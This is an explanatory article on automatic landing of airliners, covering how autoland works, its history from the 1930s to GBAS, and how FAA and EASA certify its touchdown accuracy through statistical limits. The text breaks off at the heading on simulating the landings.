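# Automatic Landing of Passenger Aircraft: How It Is Certified and Why Pilots Remain the Backup

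## What is an automatic landing, and how does it work?

An automatic landing, or autoland, is a landing in which the aircraft's computers fly the final approach, raise the nose just before touchdown, put the wheels on the runway and, on most airliners, then steer along the centreline. The pilots supervise. Airlines need autoland chiefly for fog, when a pilot cannot see enough outside in time to land by hand. The equipment is common. Airbus specialist Julien Bernage explained in *LVO (Low Visibility Operations)* (2025), a presentation to an International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) seminar, that Airbus includes it in the basic design of its airliners.

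The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) legally defines an automatic landing system as "the airborne equipment which provides automatic control of the aeroplane during approach and landing" in *CS AWO.B.CATIII.101 Applicability* (2022). The definition does not mention weather. According to Airbus' handbook for airlines, *Getting to Grips with Category II and III Operations* (2001), crews commonly make automatic landings in clear air too, provided that the airport's radio signals are accurate enough and nothing on the ground disturbs them.

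An ordinary autopilot can hold a height, heading or speed and follow radio beams towards a runway, but at some point a pilot has to switch it off and land. *Criteria for Approval/Authorization of All Weather Operations (AWO)* (2018), from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), allows an autopilot to fly the approach in moderately bad visibility down to 100 ft, where the pilot, who must have the lights in view by then, takes over. An autoland system also flies the last 100 ft. To do this, it needs a precise measurement of height, control programs for the flare (the nose-up manoeuvre that slows the descent) and the rollout along the runway, command of the rudder, and enough duplication to cope with a fault at a height where the pilots have little time to step in.

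### What the aircraft measures

Most autolands depend on the instrument landing system (ILS), a pair of radio beams from the airport. One of them, the localizer, marks the runway centreline. Its aerials stand in a row, usually 300 to 400 m beyond the far end of the runway, and transmit two tones, at 90 Hz and 150 Hz. The 90 Hz tone is stronger to the left of the centreline, as the approaching pilot sees it, and the 150 Hz tone is stronger to the right. The receiver on board subtracts one from the other. The difference is zero on the centreline and, within a few degrees either side, grows in proportion to the angle. Germany's air accident investigation bureau, the BFU, gives this description in its report on a Boeing 777 that left the runway at Munich in 2011. The report also explains clearly how that aircraft's autoland works.

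The second beam, the glide slope, works the same way as the first, but vertically. A mast beside the runway, roughly 1,000 ft past the threshold, transmits the signal that marks the descent path, which normally slopes at 3 degrees.

Both beams measure an angle rather than a distance, so the same reading corresponds to a smaller error as the aircraft gets closer. On a typical installation, the glide slope needle reaches the end of its scale at about 0.7 degrees off the path. That is an error of about 350 ft at a height of 1,500 ft, but only about 12 ft at a height of 50 ft, where a computer that kept following the needle would be reacting to trivial errors. The mast also stands to one side of the runway, which distorts the path close in, and the aircraft soon passes it. Even if the glide slope were perfect, the aircraft would have to leave it before landing because it would be descending too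 fast. At a ground speed of 140 knots, a 3-degree path means sinking at 12.4 ft per second, and the FAA's *Airworthiness Approval of Airborne Systems used for Takeoff, Precision Approach, Landing* uses 10 ft per second as its usual yardstick for the hardest touchdown the structure should have to take.

The radio altimeter replaces the beam. It sends a signal straight down and times the echo, which takes about a tenth of a millionth of a second to return from 50 ft. This gives the height above whatever is directly below, which the flare requires. A barometric altimeter, which works from air pressure, cannot measure that height as precisely. However, the radio altimeter's reading jumps over uneven ground, such as a sea wall or a steep slope just short of the runway.

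The computers also use other sensors. Inertial instruments (gyroscopes and accelerometers) measure pitch, bank and acceleration, air-data probes measure airspeed, and switches on the landing gear detect weight on the wheels. On the 777, if the computers detect that a vehicle or another aircraft is disturbing the ILS, they briefly disregard its beams and use the inertial data to hold the aircraft's attitude steady.

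The GBAS landing system (GLS) is an alternative to the ILS that does not use beams. The aircraft calculates its position from navigation satellites, with corrections from a ground station at the airport. Once the crew have selected the approach, the same station sends the aircraft a description of the correct path. The onboard equipment computes how far the aircraft is from that path and passes the result to the autopilot in the form an ILS receiver would use. According to Airbus' *Autoland Tests* (2023), Airbus autolands work with either system, whether all engines are running or one is out.

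### From 1,500 feet to taxi speed

To arm the approach, the crew first tune the ILS and steer the aircraft towards the centreline, by hand or with the autopilot. They then press a button that sets the autopilot to follow the beams once the aircraft meets them. The aircraft usually meets the localizer first. As the needle starts to move in from the side, the autopilot turns the aircraft onto the centreline, which is called "capture". The aircraft then meets the glide slope from below, and the autopilot lowers the nose to start the descent. On most approaches, both captures are complete well above 1,500 ft.

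From here the computers run a loop many times a second, measuring the error and commanding a correction. If the aircraft is 0.1 degrees right of the centreline, the computer commands a small bank to the left and reduces the bank as the error shrinks. The inertial sensors supply the rate of drift, so the computer can ease off early and keep the aircraft from weaving. The computer must also respond less strongly to the same angle as the aircraft gets closer, because 0.1 degrees is about 50 ft of sideways error at 30,000 ft from the localizer aerials but about 17 ft at 10,000 ft. A separate loop, the autothrottle, moves the thrust levers to hold the speed. The FAA expects the speed to stay within five knots of the target, disregarding changes caused by gusts, until the levers close for landing.

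At about 1,500 ft above the ground, the 777's three autopilot computers test themselves and compare results. If these checks pass, the pilots' main display shows LAND 3 or LAND 2, depending on how much redundancy remains, and the rollout mode arms. The BFU notes that without one of these messages, the flare mode will not work and the aircraft cannot land itself. An Airbus shows CAT 3 DUAL or CAT 3 SINGLE for the same purpose.

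To track the centreline in a 25-knot crosswind at 140 knots, an aircraft has to point about 10 degrees into the wind. Its wheels should not meet the runway at that angle, so before touchdown the system uses the rudder to turn the nose towards the runway heading. On many types, it also lowers the upwind wing a little to stop the aircraft drifting. The timing of this manoeuvre varies by aircraft type. The FAA asks that it resemble a pilot's own technique.

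The 777 starts its flare at about 50 ft, and between 50 and 25 ft the autothrottle pulls the thrust levers back to idle. The Airbus A320 starts its flare slightly lower. FlyByWire Simulations, which builds a replica of the A320 for home flight simulators, gives 350 ft for the switch to the landing mode, 40 ft for the flare and 30 ft for idle thrust. A simulator guide is less authoritative than the manufacturer's manual, but the order of events is the same.

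On the 777, rollout mode takes over below 2 ft. The computers steer along the localizer, whose signal is still available because its aerials stand at the far end of the runway. They use the rudder at high speed, but it becomes less effective as the aircraft slows, and nosewheel steering has to replace it. The system must also lower the nose gently after the main wheels touch. Automatic brakes, if the crew have set them, slow the aircraft. At a safe taxi speed, a pilot presses the disconnect switch on the control column and steers off the runway by hand. The autopilot keeps following the localizer until a pilot disconnects it.

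### The flare as a formula

Manufacturers do not all use the same flare law, and the real ones contain corrections for wind, weight and much else. The core idea is simple, though: the lower the aircraft, the slower it should be sinking. A version with round numbers is

commanded descent rate = 2 + (height ÷ 5),

with height in feet and the rate in feet per second. At 50 ft the formula gives 12 ft per second, almost exactly the rate on a 3-degree path at 140 knots, so the flare starts without a jerk. If the aircraft follows the command perfectly, it descends like this:

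| Height (ft) | Commanded descent (ft per second) | Seconds since flare began |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 12 | 0 |
| 40 | 10 | 0.9 |
| 30 | 8 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 6 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 4 | 5.5 |
| 0 | 2 | 9.0 |

If a gust pushes the aircraft down so that at 30 ft it is sinking at 10 ft per second instead of the commanded 8, the computer calculates an error of 2 ft per second and raises the nose in proportion. A moment later, it repeats the calculation with the new height and sink rate. Because the commanded sink rate depends on height, not time, an aircraft that descends too fast reaches the lower commanded rates sooner and gets a stronger correction.

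Without the constant 2, the commanded descent rate would shrink to zero along with the height, and the aircraft would float above the runway without ever touching down. A larger constant gives a firmer landing but uses less runway. With a touchdown rate of 3 ft per second, and the same 12 at the start, the flare lasts 7.7 seconds instead of 9.0, and the aircraft lands about 300 ft earlier. Actual practice seems closer to the firmer setting. By the BFU's timings, the 777 at Munich crossed the threshold at 50 ft and its first wheels touched seven seconds later, about 420 m down the runway. That was only one landing, and a disturbed one, but it suggests the made-up numbers are roughly right.

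### What is left for the pilots

The crew still have a lot to do during an automatic landing, because airliner autoland of this kind does not choose a runway or prepare the aircraft to land on it. The crew choose the approach, extend the flaps in stages, lower the landing gear, set the target speed, and arm the automatic brakes and the spoilers (panels on the wing that reduce lift after touchdown). They also have to read the mode display. Fly Away Simulation, a website for simulator users, warns that a lit approach button does not prove that the aircraft will flare. After touchdown, the crew normally select reverse thrust themselves. They also decide whether to land, and can disconnect the autopilot or order a go-around, in which the aircraft abandons the approach and climbs away.

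### Categories, decision height and runway visual range

The rules for that decision use two quantities, decision height and runway visual range (RVR). Decision height is the height at which the pilots must go around unless they have the required view of the runway or its lights. For the lowest approaches, they read it from the radio altimeter. RVR is the distance over which a pilot on the centreline can see the runway's markings or lights. Instruments beside the runway measure it by how much light the fog absorbs or scatters.

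A pilot on approach usually cannot see as far as the runway visual range (RVR). RVR describes what a pilot would see along the runway, but a pilot on approach looks down at a slant through the fog, and the aircraft's nose hides the nearest ground. Airbus cites twenty years of British fog data in which the slanting view was shorter than the RVR nine times out of ten. In the handbook's worked example, a pilot who needs to see 90 m of lights from a decision height of 100 ft needs an RVR of about 325 m.

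Regulators sort approaches into categories by these two numbers. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/2237* (2021), which has applied since October 2022, sets the current European limits. The FAA's limits for the United States are nearly identical once converted from feet.

| Category | Decision height | RVR, European Union | RVR, United States |
|---|---|---|---|
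| I | 200 ft or more | 550 m or more (or visibility of 800 m) | 1,800 ft or more |
| II | 100 ft up to 200 ft | 300 m or more | 1,000 ft or more |
| III | below 100 ft, or none | below 300 m, or no limit | below 1,000 ft |

Category III is no longer divided into IIIA, IIIB and IIIC in the United States or Europe, although many books and websites still use those divisions. IIIC meant no decision height and no minimum visibility. The FAA dropped the divisions in 2011, though the old labelling remained on some American charts. The European regulation has a single Category III, and EASA's guidance, reproduced by the training company Sassofia (2023), states that it has no such subdivisions.

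The minimum RVR now depends on the aircraft's equipment. Bernage gives a minimum of 175 m for a decision height between 50 and 100 ft, where the aircraft needs no automatic rollout. Below 50 ft, or with no decision height, the minimum is 125 m if the rollout system is fail-passive (after a fault it disconnects harmlessly and the pilot takes over) and 75 m if it is fail-operational (it can complete the rollout after a single fault). At 140 knots an aircraft covers 75 m in about one second. No pilot could land by eye in that visibility, and the rules do not require pilots to see anything before touchdown if the aircraft has a fail-operational landing and rollout system. The FAA sets its limit at 300 ft RVR, its equivalent of 75 m, mainly because pilots cannot see well enough below that to leave the runway and taxi.

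Category III and autoland are closely related but not the same. Airbus requires autoland for every Category III approach in its aircraft, but the FAA also approves some systems with which the pilot lands by hand, following guidance on a transparent head-up display.

### Wind limits and how often crews use autoland

Autoland suits fog better than storms because it can only be used within set wind limits. For the Boeing 747-400, these are 25 knots of headwind, 10 knots of tailwind and 25 knots of crosswind, or only 5 knots of crosswind if an engine has failed. Other aircraft types have their own limits, and an article on the European Commission's research website gives a general crosswind limit of 46 km per hour (also 25 knots). These limits seldom prevent autoland in fog, since thick fog and strong wind rarely occur together. On rough, gusty days, the pilot usually lands the aircraft.

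That helps to explain why automatic landings are so rare. The same article puts them at about 1% of commercial flights "by some estimates". The estimate is weaker than its appearance on a European Commission page suggests, because the page links it to Flight Deck Friend, a website run by pilots, and not to an official count. It is still the best figure available, and the order of magnitude is believable, because most airports seldom have fog thick enough to require an autoland and few have the ground equipment. Some of that 1% will also be landings that crews made in good weather for practice or to check the system.

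## How did airliners come to land themselves?

Aircraft could land themselves almost thirty years before any airline passenger experienced even part of an automatic landing. On 23 August 1937, two US Army captains, Carl Crane and George Holloman, took off from Dayton, Ohio, in a Fokker transport with the engineer Raymond Stout on board. Five radio beacons stood around a nearby airfield. According to Air & Space's *The First Autolanding*, the crew turned on receivers that Crane had developed, and the aircraft then descended and landed without their help. The captains won a trophy for it, but the Army never pursued fully automatic landing.

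The Fokker's top speed was only 137 mph, and slow aircraft can avoid the flare, the hardest part of the problem. Around the end of the war, British researchers at Defford automatically landed a Boeing 247, a small American airliner, using the American SCS 51 radio beams, from which the ILS later developed. The Boeing approached so slowly, and on such a shallow path, that it could fly straight onto the runway without a flare. Some accounts have it landing in complete darkness. According to a post in the pilots' forum thread *The first autoland in commercial service?*, based on a memoir by Frank Griffiths, who worked on the trials, none of the pilots would allow this, and they all switched the lights on at about 100 ft.

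A faster, heavier aircraft needs a flare, and the beams of the 1940s could not guide one.

### Why Britain chose full automation

Britain formed the Blind Landing Experimental Unit (BLEU) in 1945 and 1946 to work on the problem for both military and civil aircraft. One of its staff, Taylor (1945), in *Automatic Blind Landing*, explained why it set out to automate the whole landing. (The surviving copy carries two dates, October 1945 and April 1948. The later one seems likelier, since Taylor already had results from a hundred recorded approaches.)

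With SCS 51, a skilful pilot could descend to 200 or 250 ft, and could then land if the ground was in sight. Below that height in fog, the pilot had to fly a difficult manoeuvre using separate instruments. One remedy was to show the pilot a picture of the runway, but Taylor doubted that radio could produce one, because waves short enough to give a sharp picture might not penetrate all weather. Without a picture, a pilot landing blind had to combine readings from gyroscopes and radio receivers and move the controls accordingly, and a machine could do that as well. Taylor left open whether a "black box" with fixed rules could fully replace a pilot, who adapts to the situation.

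The autopilots of the day were not good enough for automatic landing. Their makers had designed them for cruising, but control surfaces have less effect at low speed, so correcting the same error takes a larger movement. The unit's first autopilot moved the ailerons by no more than about one degree for each degree of unwanted bank, which was too little. Its replacement, from the British firm Smiths, responded more strongly, but its level reference could become inaccurate during turns. The engineers fixed this by feeding the signal from a sideslip-sensing pendulum to the ailerons during the approach.

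With that change, the aircraft's average error from the centreline over the hundred approaches was 21 yards. The edge of a 150 ft wide runway is 25 yards from its centreline, so the system could guide an aircraft to a runway but was not accurate enough to land it reliably. Nearly half of the remaining scatter came from the radio beam and the rest from the control of the aircraft.

### Replacing the beams near the ground

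Taylor doubted that an aircraft could follow a fixed glide path below 200 ft even if the beam were perfect. The unit therefore dropped the glide slope for the last part of the descent and used a radio altimeter, controlling the aircraft so that

H + k × (dH/dt) = 0,

where H is the height, dH/dt is the rate at which it changes, and k is a number of seconds. In other words, the sink rate should equal the height divided by k. The most satisfactory value in the trials was about 4.5 seconds, which means sinking at 10 ft per second at 45 ft and at 4 ft per second at 18 ft. Pilots landing by eye followed a curve of the same shape with a k of about 1.5 seconds, so they flared later and more sharply than the machine.

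As written, this formula has the fault described earlier, that the aircraft never quite reaches the ground. Taylor wanted a touchdown at about 2 ft per second. Measuring the height from an imaginary surface 9 ft below the runway would give that rate, since 9 divided by 4.5 is 2. Two decades later, the computers on the Trident airliner used the same idea, holding the descent rate to one-fifth of the height, as in the worked example in the previous section.

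The unit used leader cable for sideways guidance. Two cables, each about a mile long, ran along either side of the runway approach, and a detector on the aircraft used their magnetic fields to find the line midway between them. *The development of Automatic Landing*, a forum history by Roy Easson, a scientist who worked at the unit from 1955 to 1958, traces the idea to a First World War system for guiding ships. Leader cable worked well, and about a dozen RAF stations installed it, but few civil airports had room for the cables, and Easson considers it a dead end. Meanwhile, by 1958 the unit had made landings with the ILS localizer alone, and in the early 1960s new aerials from Standard Telephones & Cables made the localizer accurate enough at ordinary sites.

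The unit demonstrated the complete system on 3 July 1950 in a small de Havilland Devon. Bigger aircraft followed slowly because the unit had other priorities until 1954, when the RAF asked for automatic landing on its nuclear bombers. A BLEU test pilot explains in *The night London Airport was mine* that the bombers would have to scatter to other airfields in a nuclear attack, whatever the weather. The Vulcan bomber's system entered service in 1961 but seems to have seen little use. Easson quotes a retired airman who asked a Vulcan's pilot at an air show about the automatic landing switches and was told that nobody on the squadron knew what they were for.

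By October 1958 the unit had made more than 2,000 fully automatic landings. Its brief for newsreel companies, *B.L.E.U. Demonstration* (1958), describes the sequence. The aircraft followed the ordinary beams to about 300 ft, where an automatic switch engaged the landing equipment. Lower down, the throttles closed, and at about 20 ft the autopilot turned the nose to remove any drift. At touchdown the pilot disconnected the system and steered by following an instrument, so the rollout was not yet automatic. Tuning the system had taken some effort. Early in 1958 Easson's Canberra jet tended to land nosewheel first, but by 20 August he could write "hands and feet off" in his logbook.

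Charnley, the unit's superintendent, was now confident about the system's accuracy. His *Blind Landing* (1959) reported that in extensive flight tests in all weathers, the system had performed much better than pilots landing manually in good visibility. The result is more impressive because the pilots had the easier conditions. But the comparison came from the people who had built the system, and they used test aircraft with specialist crews.

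American officials remained doubtful and wanted the pilot to keep flying the aircraft. Ferrier (2024), in *Blind Faith*, describes an FAA plan to place small radio beacons along both sides of a runway so that a cockpit screen could draw its outline. BLEU had studied the same idea and concluded that it would overload the pilot while providing too little information. In 1961 the FAA sent a Douglas DC-7 to the unit's airfield at Bedford to test the British system. Easson writes that these trials and further ones in the United States convinced the FAA. Ferrier agrees that the FAA accepted the system as workable and safe, but adds that the agency continued developing its own alternative for some time.

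### One accident in ten million landings

Charnley identified safety and reliability as the remaining problem for airline use. The BLEU system had a single channel, or one chain of sensors, computer and motors, so one fault close to the ground could cause a crash. Two thousand test landings were too few to measure the risk of such a rare event. Even if none had ended in an accident, the usual statistical rule would have supported only a claim that the accident rate was below about one in 670 landings.

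The Air Registration Board, then Britain's airworthiness authority, needed a numerical safety target for designers. *Breaking through the 10⁶ barrier* (Howard, 1992) cites a study of equipment reliability for automatic landing that Howard and G. S. Bishop wrote for one of the board's committees in March 1960. The board issued working requirements in 1961. The eventual target was that automatic landing should cause no more than one fatal accident in ten million landings. The usual explanation is that roughly one landing in a million then ended in a fatal accident, so a system ten times safer would add little to the risk passengers already ran.

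The number was firm, but Mayes, an engineer at Smiths, noted in *Autolanding and Safety* that the requirements still existed only as technical notes and working drafts. He attributed this to the board's reluctance to invent arbitrary regulations for something so new.

Proving an accident rate of one in ten million by counting landings would take about thirty million landings without an accident, so engineers had to calculate the rate from the failure rates of the parts. The calculation ruled out relying on a single channel. Suppose, for illustration, that a channel fails once in 1,000 hours and that any failure in the last 30 seconds is fatal. One landing in 120,000 would then end in a crash, over eighty times the target. With three channels, where any two that agree can outvote the third, an accident requires two failures in the same 30 seconds. The chance of that is about one in five billion,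 provided that no single cause can disable two channels at once.

### The Trident and the Caravelle

Hawker Siddeley built the Trident, a three-engined jet, for British European Airways (BEA), whose domestic flights into London were badly disrupted by fog. In 1959 BEA ordered a landing system for it from Smiths, with three channels that shared no elements. A BEA fitter recalls in Easson's thread that there were three of almost everything, that the generators had to be fully separate, and that each gyroscope cost £3,000, the price of a small house.

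The three channels never matched perfectly, so at first the system kept disconnecting channels that were working properly. The makers solved this by building a controlled amount of slack into the switches that compared the channels. The VC10, a larger British airliner, instead used two channels, each with its own monitoring.

France had started from a simpler design. The Caravelle, a twin-engined jet from Sud Aviation, gained approval for Category IIIA landings in 1967 with a single-channel autopilot, according to *The first autoland in commercial service?*. This is consistent with the arithmetic above because the autopilot only had to fail harmlessly, not keep working after a fault, in visibility where the pilot would still see some lights and could take over. An accident would then require both a failure and a pilot who could not recover from it. The contributor who gives the history also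 credits the aircraft's lightly loaded wing and the gentle change of attitude it needed in the flare.

That contributor calls the Caravelle the only aircraft ever approved to that limit with one channel, but another remembers the BAC One-Eleven doing the same later. An account quoted in a separate thread, *Trident Autoland*, reverses the order of development, with fail-operational landing first and a fail-passive version added later so that airlines could keep flying with a fault. The single-channel account is more detailed, but it also rests on a forum post.

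### Which landing was the first?

Four flights by three airlines have some claim to be the first automatic landing with passengers, partly because people have used the phrase to mean different things. The table also includes two test flights that people often confuse with these four.

| Date | Flight | What was automatic | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 September 1962 | Caravelle prototype | The landing | Test flight |
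| 10 June 1965 | BEA Trident, Paris to London | The flare | Passengers, fair weather |
| 4 November 1966 | Trident test aircraft, Heathrow | The landing | Test flight in dense fog |
| 27 February 1967 | Pan American Boeing 727, Montego Bay to New York | The landing, in pitch, roll and yaw | Passengers, Category I ground equipment |
| 16 May 1967 | BEA Trident, Nice to London | The landing, through touchdown | Passengers, no low-visibility approval yet |
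| 9 January 1969 | Air Inter Caravelle, Lyon to Paris | The approach and landing | Passengers, fog with an RVR of 200 m |

The 1965 date is the easiest to settle. Ferrier gives 6 October for the Trident flight, but a trade journal had already reported it in July. *Ear-to-ground* (1965) records eighty passengers arriving at Heathrow on 10 June, a week after the Air Registration Board approved the equipment. The journal called it an "Autoflare" landing. The two-channel system raised the nose for touchdown, while the pilot apparently still had to keep the aircraft straight. That November, the aviation minister Roy Jenkins told Parliament that a completely automatic system needed more research before it could be certificated for civil use (Hansard, 1965). BEA's June flight was therefore the first automatic flare with passengers, but not a fully automatic landing.

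The same evidence refutes another popular story, that a BEA airline flight landed itself at Heathrow in 40 m visibility on 4 November 1964. The board had not approved even the automatic flare by then. The story probably comes from the Trident test aircraft's fog landing, which *Trident Autoland* dates to 4 November 1966.

Pan American carefully described its landing as the first fully automatic one in all three axes on a scheduled passenger flight. It came eleven weeks before the Trident's equivalent. Neither airline could rely on automatic landing in thick fog, because Kennedy airport's instrument landing system met only the Category I standard and the Trident was not approved for Category II automatic landings until 1968.

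Air Inter, a French domestic airline, was the first to land passengers automatically in Category IIIA conditions. On 9 January 1969 the cloud base at Paris was 20 m, and the airline made seven more automatic landings in these conditions the same day. An article in Airbus' safety magazine later called the first of them the first fully automatic landing of a commercial aircraft with passengers, which is too broad given what Pan American and BEA had done in 1967. It is also not certain that the landing was fully automatic. The contributor who lists it as automatic wrote in *Trident Autoland* that the Caravelle's pilots flared by hand below 50 ft. He may have been thinking of the aircraft's 1964 approval for Category II, which had that restriction. Caravelles had made about 3,500 automatic touchdowns by early 1967, so this one was probably automatic too.

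BEA took longer to reach the same conditions. According to *The Advance Towards Category Three Automatic Landings* (1971), its captains still had to see the runway from at least 100 ft to monitor the rest of the landing. The Trident gained approval for Category IIIA in 1972, with a decision height of 12 ft, and for Category IIIB in 1975. These categories had grown out of the British programme. Airlines would not have waited for approval to land in zero visibility, so regulators divided the goal into steps, and airlines could use each step while engineers worked on the next.

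### How American approval loosened

The FAA's *Automatic Landing Systems* (1968) first allowed airlines to use autoland in Category II conditions or better, and the experience would supply data for Category IIIa. The FAA wanted about 95% of touchdowns within 27 ft of the centreline. That limit reflects how much accuracy had improved since BLEU's early approaches, which were 63 ft out on average.

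At first, manufacturers had to show by computer analysis that the aircraft would stay on the runway in the worst practical combination of winds. Under the FAA's *Automatic Landing Systems (ALS)* (1971), they instead had to show that a landing outside the permitted area was improbable, using a statistical model of wind and turbulence that the FAA supplied. The 1971 version stayed in force until 1999.

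The FAA's *Criteria for Approval of Category IIIa Landing Weather Minima* (1971) followed in December of the same year and allowed landings with an RVR as low as 700 ft. The aircraft needed two independent ways to reach the runway, and the runway needed an ILS of full Category IIIa standard. The backup could be a pilot flying by hand from computed instrument commands instead of a second autopilot, as long as a pilot of average skill could land this way as accurately as the autoland was required to. An airline started at 1,000 ft RVR and could go down to 700 ft only after spending at least six months collecting data and completing 100 successful landings in ordinary service.

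Six years later the FAA decided that it had been too cautious. In the FAA's *Criteria for Approval of Category IIIa Landing Weather Minima* (1977), it explained that the original rules were deliberately conservative and that, after considerable experience, some of them now looked "too stringent". It made two main changes:

- Aircraft with fail-operational autoland could use some runways whose ILS had previously qualified only for Category II. For landings with no decision height, the airline had to show that the system was accurate enough there.
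- Aircraft up to the size of the Boeing 727, Boeing 737 and DC-9 could make Category IIIa approaches with a fail-passive system and a decision height of 50 ft.

The first change opened more airports, and the second opened Category IIIa to smaller aircraft with cheaper equipment. The second followed the same reasoning that had been applied to the Caravelle. At 50 ft the pilots had to see enough to check that the aircraft would land in the right place. If the system failed, they had to go around unless they could see well enough to finish the landing safely by hand. The FAA excluded bigger aircraft because of their geometry, including how high the pilot's eyes are above the wheels. It gave no figures for the experience on which it based its decision, so the strength of that evidence is hard to judge.

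British researchers studied the same trade-off from 1975 to 1980. In the Economic Category 3 Programme, the former BLEU tested how well pilots could land by hand in poor visibility, or go around from very low heights, after a simpler and cheaper system had failed.

The FAA kept widening its criteria. The next revision, *Criteria for Approval of Category III Landing Weather Minima*, added Category IIIb for aircraft that could also control the rollout, and replaced the fixed list of aircraft sizes with a requirement to prove the fail-passive concept by testing. *Criteria for Approval of Category III Weather Minima* (1999) included provisions for head-up displays, satellite navigation and fail-passive landings in wide-body aircraft.

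### From a few fog-bound routes to most airliners

The early users had unusually strong reasons to pay for autoland. BEA needed to keep its Heathrow flights running, and Air Inter's busiest route, Paris to Lyon, was prone to fog at both ends. By 1980 the Trident had made more than 50,000 automatic landings in service. The VC10 had made only 3,500 when its operator cut back use of the system in 1974 to save money. Even after landing in fog, passengers could not always get home, and the BEA fitter remembers some arriving in London to find that the traffic had stopped.

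Equipment suppliers and engineers brought the technology to other aircraft. Ferrier credits Sperry with the system on Pan American's 727s and Collins with the one on the Lockheed TriStar, a wide-body jet of the 1970s. The British system had held the aircraft's attitude constant between leaving the glide slope and the flare. Collins used inertial measurements to control the path all the way down, which corrected for disturbances that the older method did not. Pilots were so impressed that they called the TriStar's autoland magic. The Caravelle's engineers went on to the Dassault Mercure and then to Airbus.

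All these aircraft used ILS, but regulators long expected something better to replace it. The microwave landing system (MLS) sweeps a narrow beam back and forth across the approach at a steady speed. The aircraft calculates its angle from the centreline using the time between the two passes, and a second beam sweeping up and down gives the vertical angle. Because the signal covers a wide area, aircraft can join from different directions or fly curved and steeper paths. The short wavelength also allows compact aerials with narrow beams, so buildings and taxiing aircraft disturb the signal less.

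Several countries competed to supply the design for MLS. Britain flew one of BLEU's former test aircraft to Berne and Tehran to demonstrate its version, but in 1978 ICAO chose the scanning-beam design favoured by the United States and Australia. ICAO later planned for MLS to replace ILS as the international standard in 1998.

The changeover never happened. MLS needed new transmitters at each runway and new receivers in each aircraft, so airlines and airports each gained little until the other had paid for its equipment. ILS had meanwhile become good enough for Category III, which removed the most urgent reason to switch. Then satellite navigation seemed likely to offer many of the same benefits with much less equipment on the ground. The FAA stopped developing MLS in 1994, and ICAO soon dropped the planned changeover. Heathrow was a rare exception. British Airways began using MLS there in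 2009 because the signal needs less protection from aircraft on the ground, which allows more landings per hour in fog.

In the same year, the FAA approved the first GBAS ground station, for Category I approaches. GLS avoids some of the cost that held MLS back, since one station can serve every runway at an airport. It is also easier to add to existing aircraft, because their autopilots can use it like an ILS. Category III took longer because the system has to detect errors in the satellite signals, including those caused by the upper atmosphere, within a few seconds. The FAA now bases its airworthiness criteria for low-visibility landings on ILS and GBAS.

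## How is an autoland system shown to land accurately enough?

A manufacturer has to show the regulator that its autoland system will land the aircraft too short no more than about once in a million landings. The same limit applies to landing too long, too far to one side or too hard. No test programme could fly enough landings to measure rates that low, so most of the evidence comes from computer simulation. The manufacturer also flies real landings, usually about a hundred, mainly to check that the simulated aircraft behaves like the real one.

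### The American and European criteria

The American criteria are in Advisory Circular 20-191 (AC 20-191), which the FAA issued on 20 May 2026. It replaces the equipment requirements in two older circulars, one from 1999 on Category III and another on Categories I and II. The older circulars also covered how airlines get permission to fly such approaches. The FAA moved that material into a separate circular, and the trade-press report *draft ac reflects changes ifr approaches* (AIN, 2018) describes the draft. The FAA has cancelled the older circulars now that both parts have been rewritten.

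AC 20-191 describes one way, acceptable to the FAA, of complying with the airworthiness regulations. It is not law, and the word "must" in it applies only to manufacturers who choose that way. Approvals granted under the older criteria remain valid, and manufacturers can keep installing those systems, even in new aircraft of the same type. Most autoland systems in service will probably be ones approved under the older criteria for many years.

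The European counterpart is EASA's *Certification Specifications and Acceptable Means of Compliance for All-weather Operations (CS-AWO)* (2022). This second issue amended and renumbered the autoland rules and added sections on head-up displays and other systems that help pilots see. CS-AWO is not law in itself either, but EASA normally makes it part of the certification basis for each new aircraft, and the manufacturer must then meet it or show an equivalent level of safety. The specifications state what the system must achieve, and the accompanying "acceptable means of compliance" give most of the numbers.

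The two sets of criteria are very similar because the regulators have long worked on them together. A December 1997 letter from a pilots' union, in the FAA's records, already discusses a harmonised draft of the Category III circular, and the FAA still accepts equivalent European criteria by agreement. But CS-AWO still covers MLS, which AC 20-191 leaves out, and EASA also sets an extra accuracy test and goes into more detail on strong winds.

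### The touchdown box

Both regulators define a box on the runway and limit how often the aircraft may land outside it. They also limit hard landings and dangerous bank angles. The table combines the FAA's figures with those in EASA's *CS AWO.A.ALS.106 Performance demonstration* (2022).

| Event | Normal conditions (FAA and EASA) | Undetected satellite fault (FAA) | One variable at its worst (EASA) |
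|---|---|---|---|
| Touchdown less than 200 ft past the threshold | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Touchdown too far along the runway | 1 in 1,000,000 (beyond 2,700 ft) | 1 in 100,000 (beyond 3,000 ft) | 1 in 100,000 (beyond 3,000 ft) |
| Outboard landing gear more than 70 ft from the centreline | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Touchdown at the structural limit load | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
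| Hazardous bank angle | 1 in 10,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The box leaves some margin on a runway 150 ft wide, where an aircraft at the 70 ft limit still has its outer tyre 5 ft inside the edge. The structural limit usually corresponds to a descent rate of 10 ft per second, and a bank is hazardous if it would make a wingtip or engine touch the ground. Each limit applies separately, so an aircraft that only just met all of them could exceed one about four times in a million landings.

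The limits for normal conditions assume that all the equipment is working. Separate criteria, which the next section explains, cover failures on board.

The satellite column applies to GLS, where a signal error can shift the aircraft's calculated position without the crew noticing. The FAA requires the manufacturer to assume that such a fault has happened. The manufacturer may count the chance that the ground station or the aircraft detects the fault, but not how rare the fault is.

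### Why test flights are not enough

If the chance of landing outside one of the limits is p, the chance of making n landings in a row within that limit is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that p is no higher than one in a million, the manufacturer needs enough consecutive good landings that a system with a higher p would have had less than a 5% chance of making them all. That takes about 3 ÷ p landings, or three million. A test aircraft making ten landings a day would need over 800 years. A single miss would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million landings.

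The FAA expects about 100 approaches in the real aircraft, but these test a much easier requirement. Of the approaches that continue below 500 ft, at least 95% should end in a successful landing rather than a go-around. A hundred approaches can test this reasonably well, since a system that succeeded only 90% of the time would have about a 6% chance of passing. However, a system that exactly met the standard would fail the test 38% of the time. A hundred landings inside the touchdown box would show only that the rate of misses is below about 3%, which is 30,000 times the permitted rate.

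### Simulating the landings

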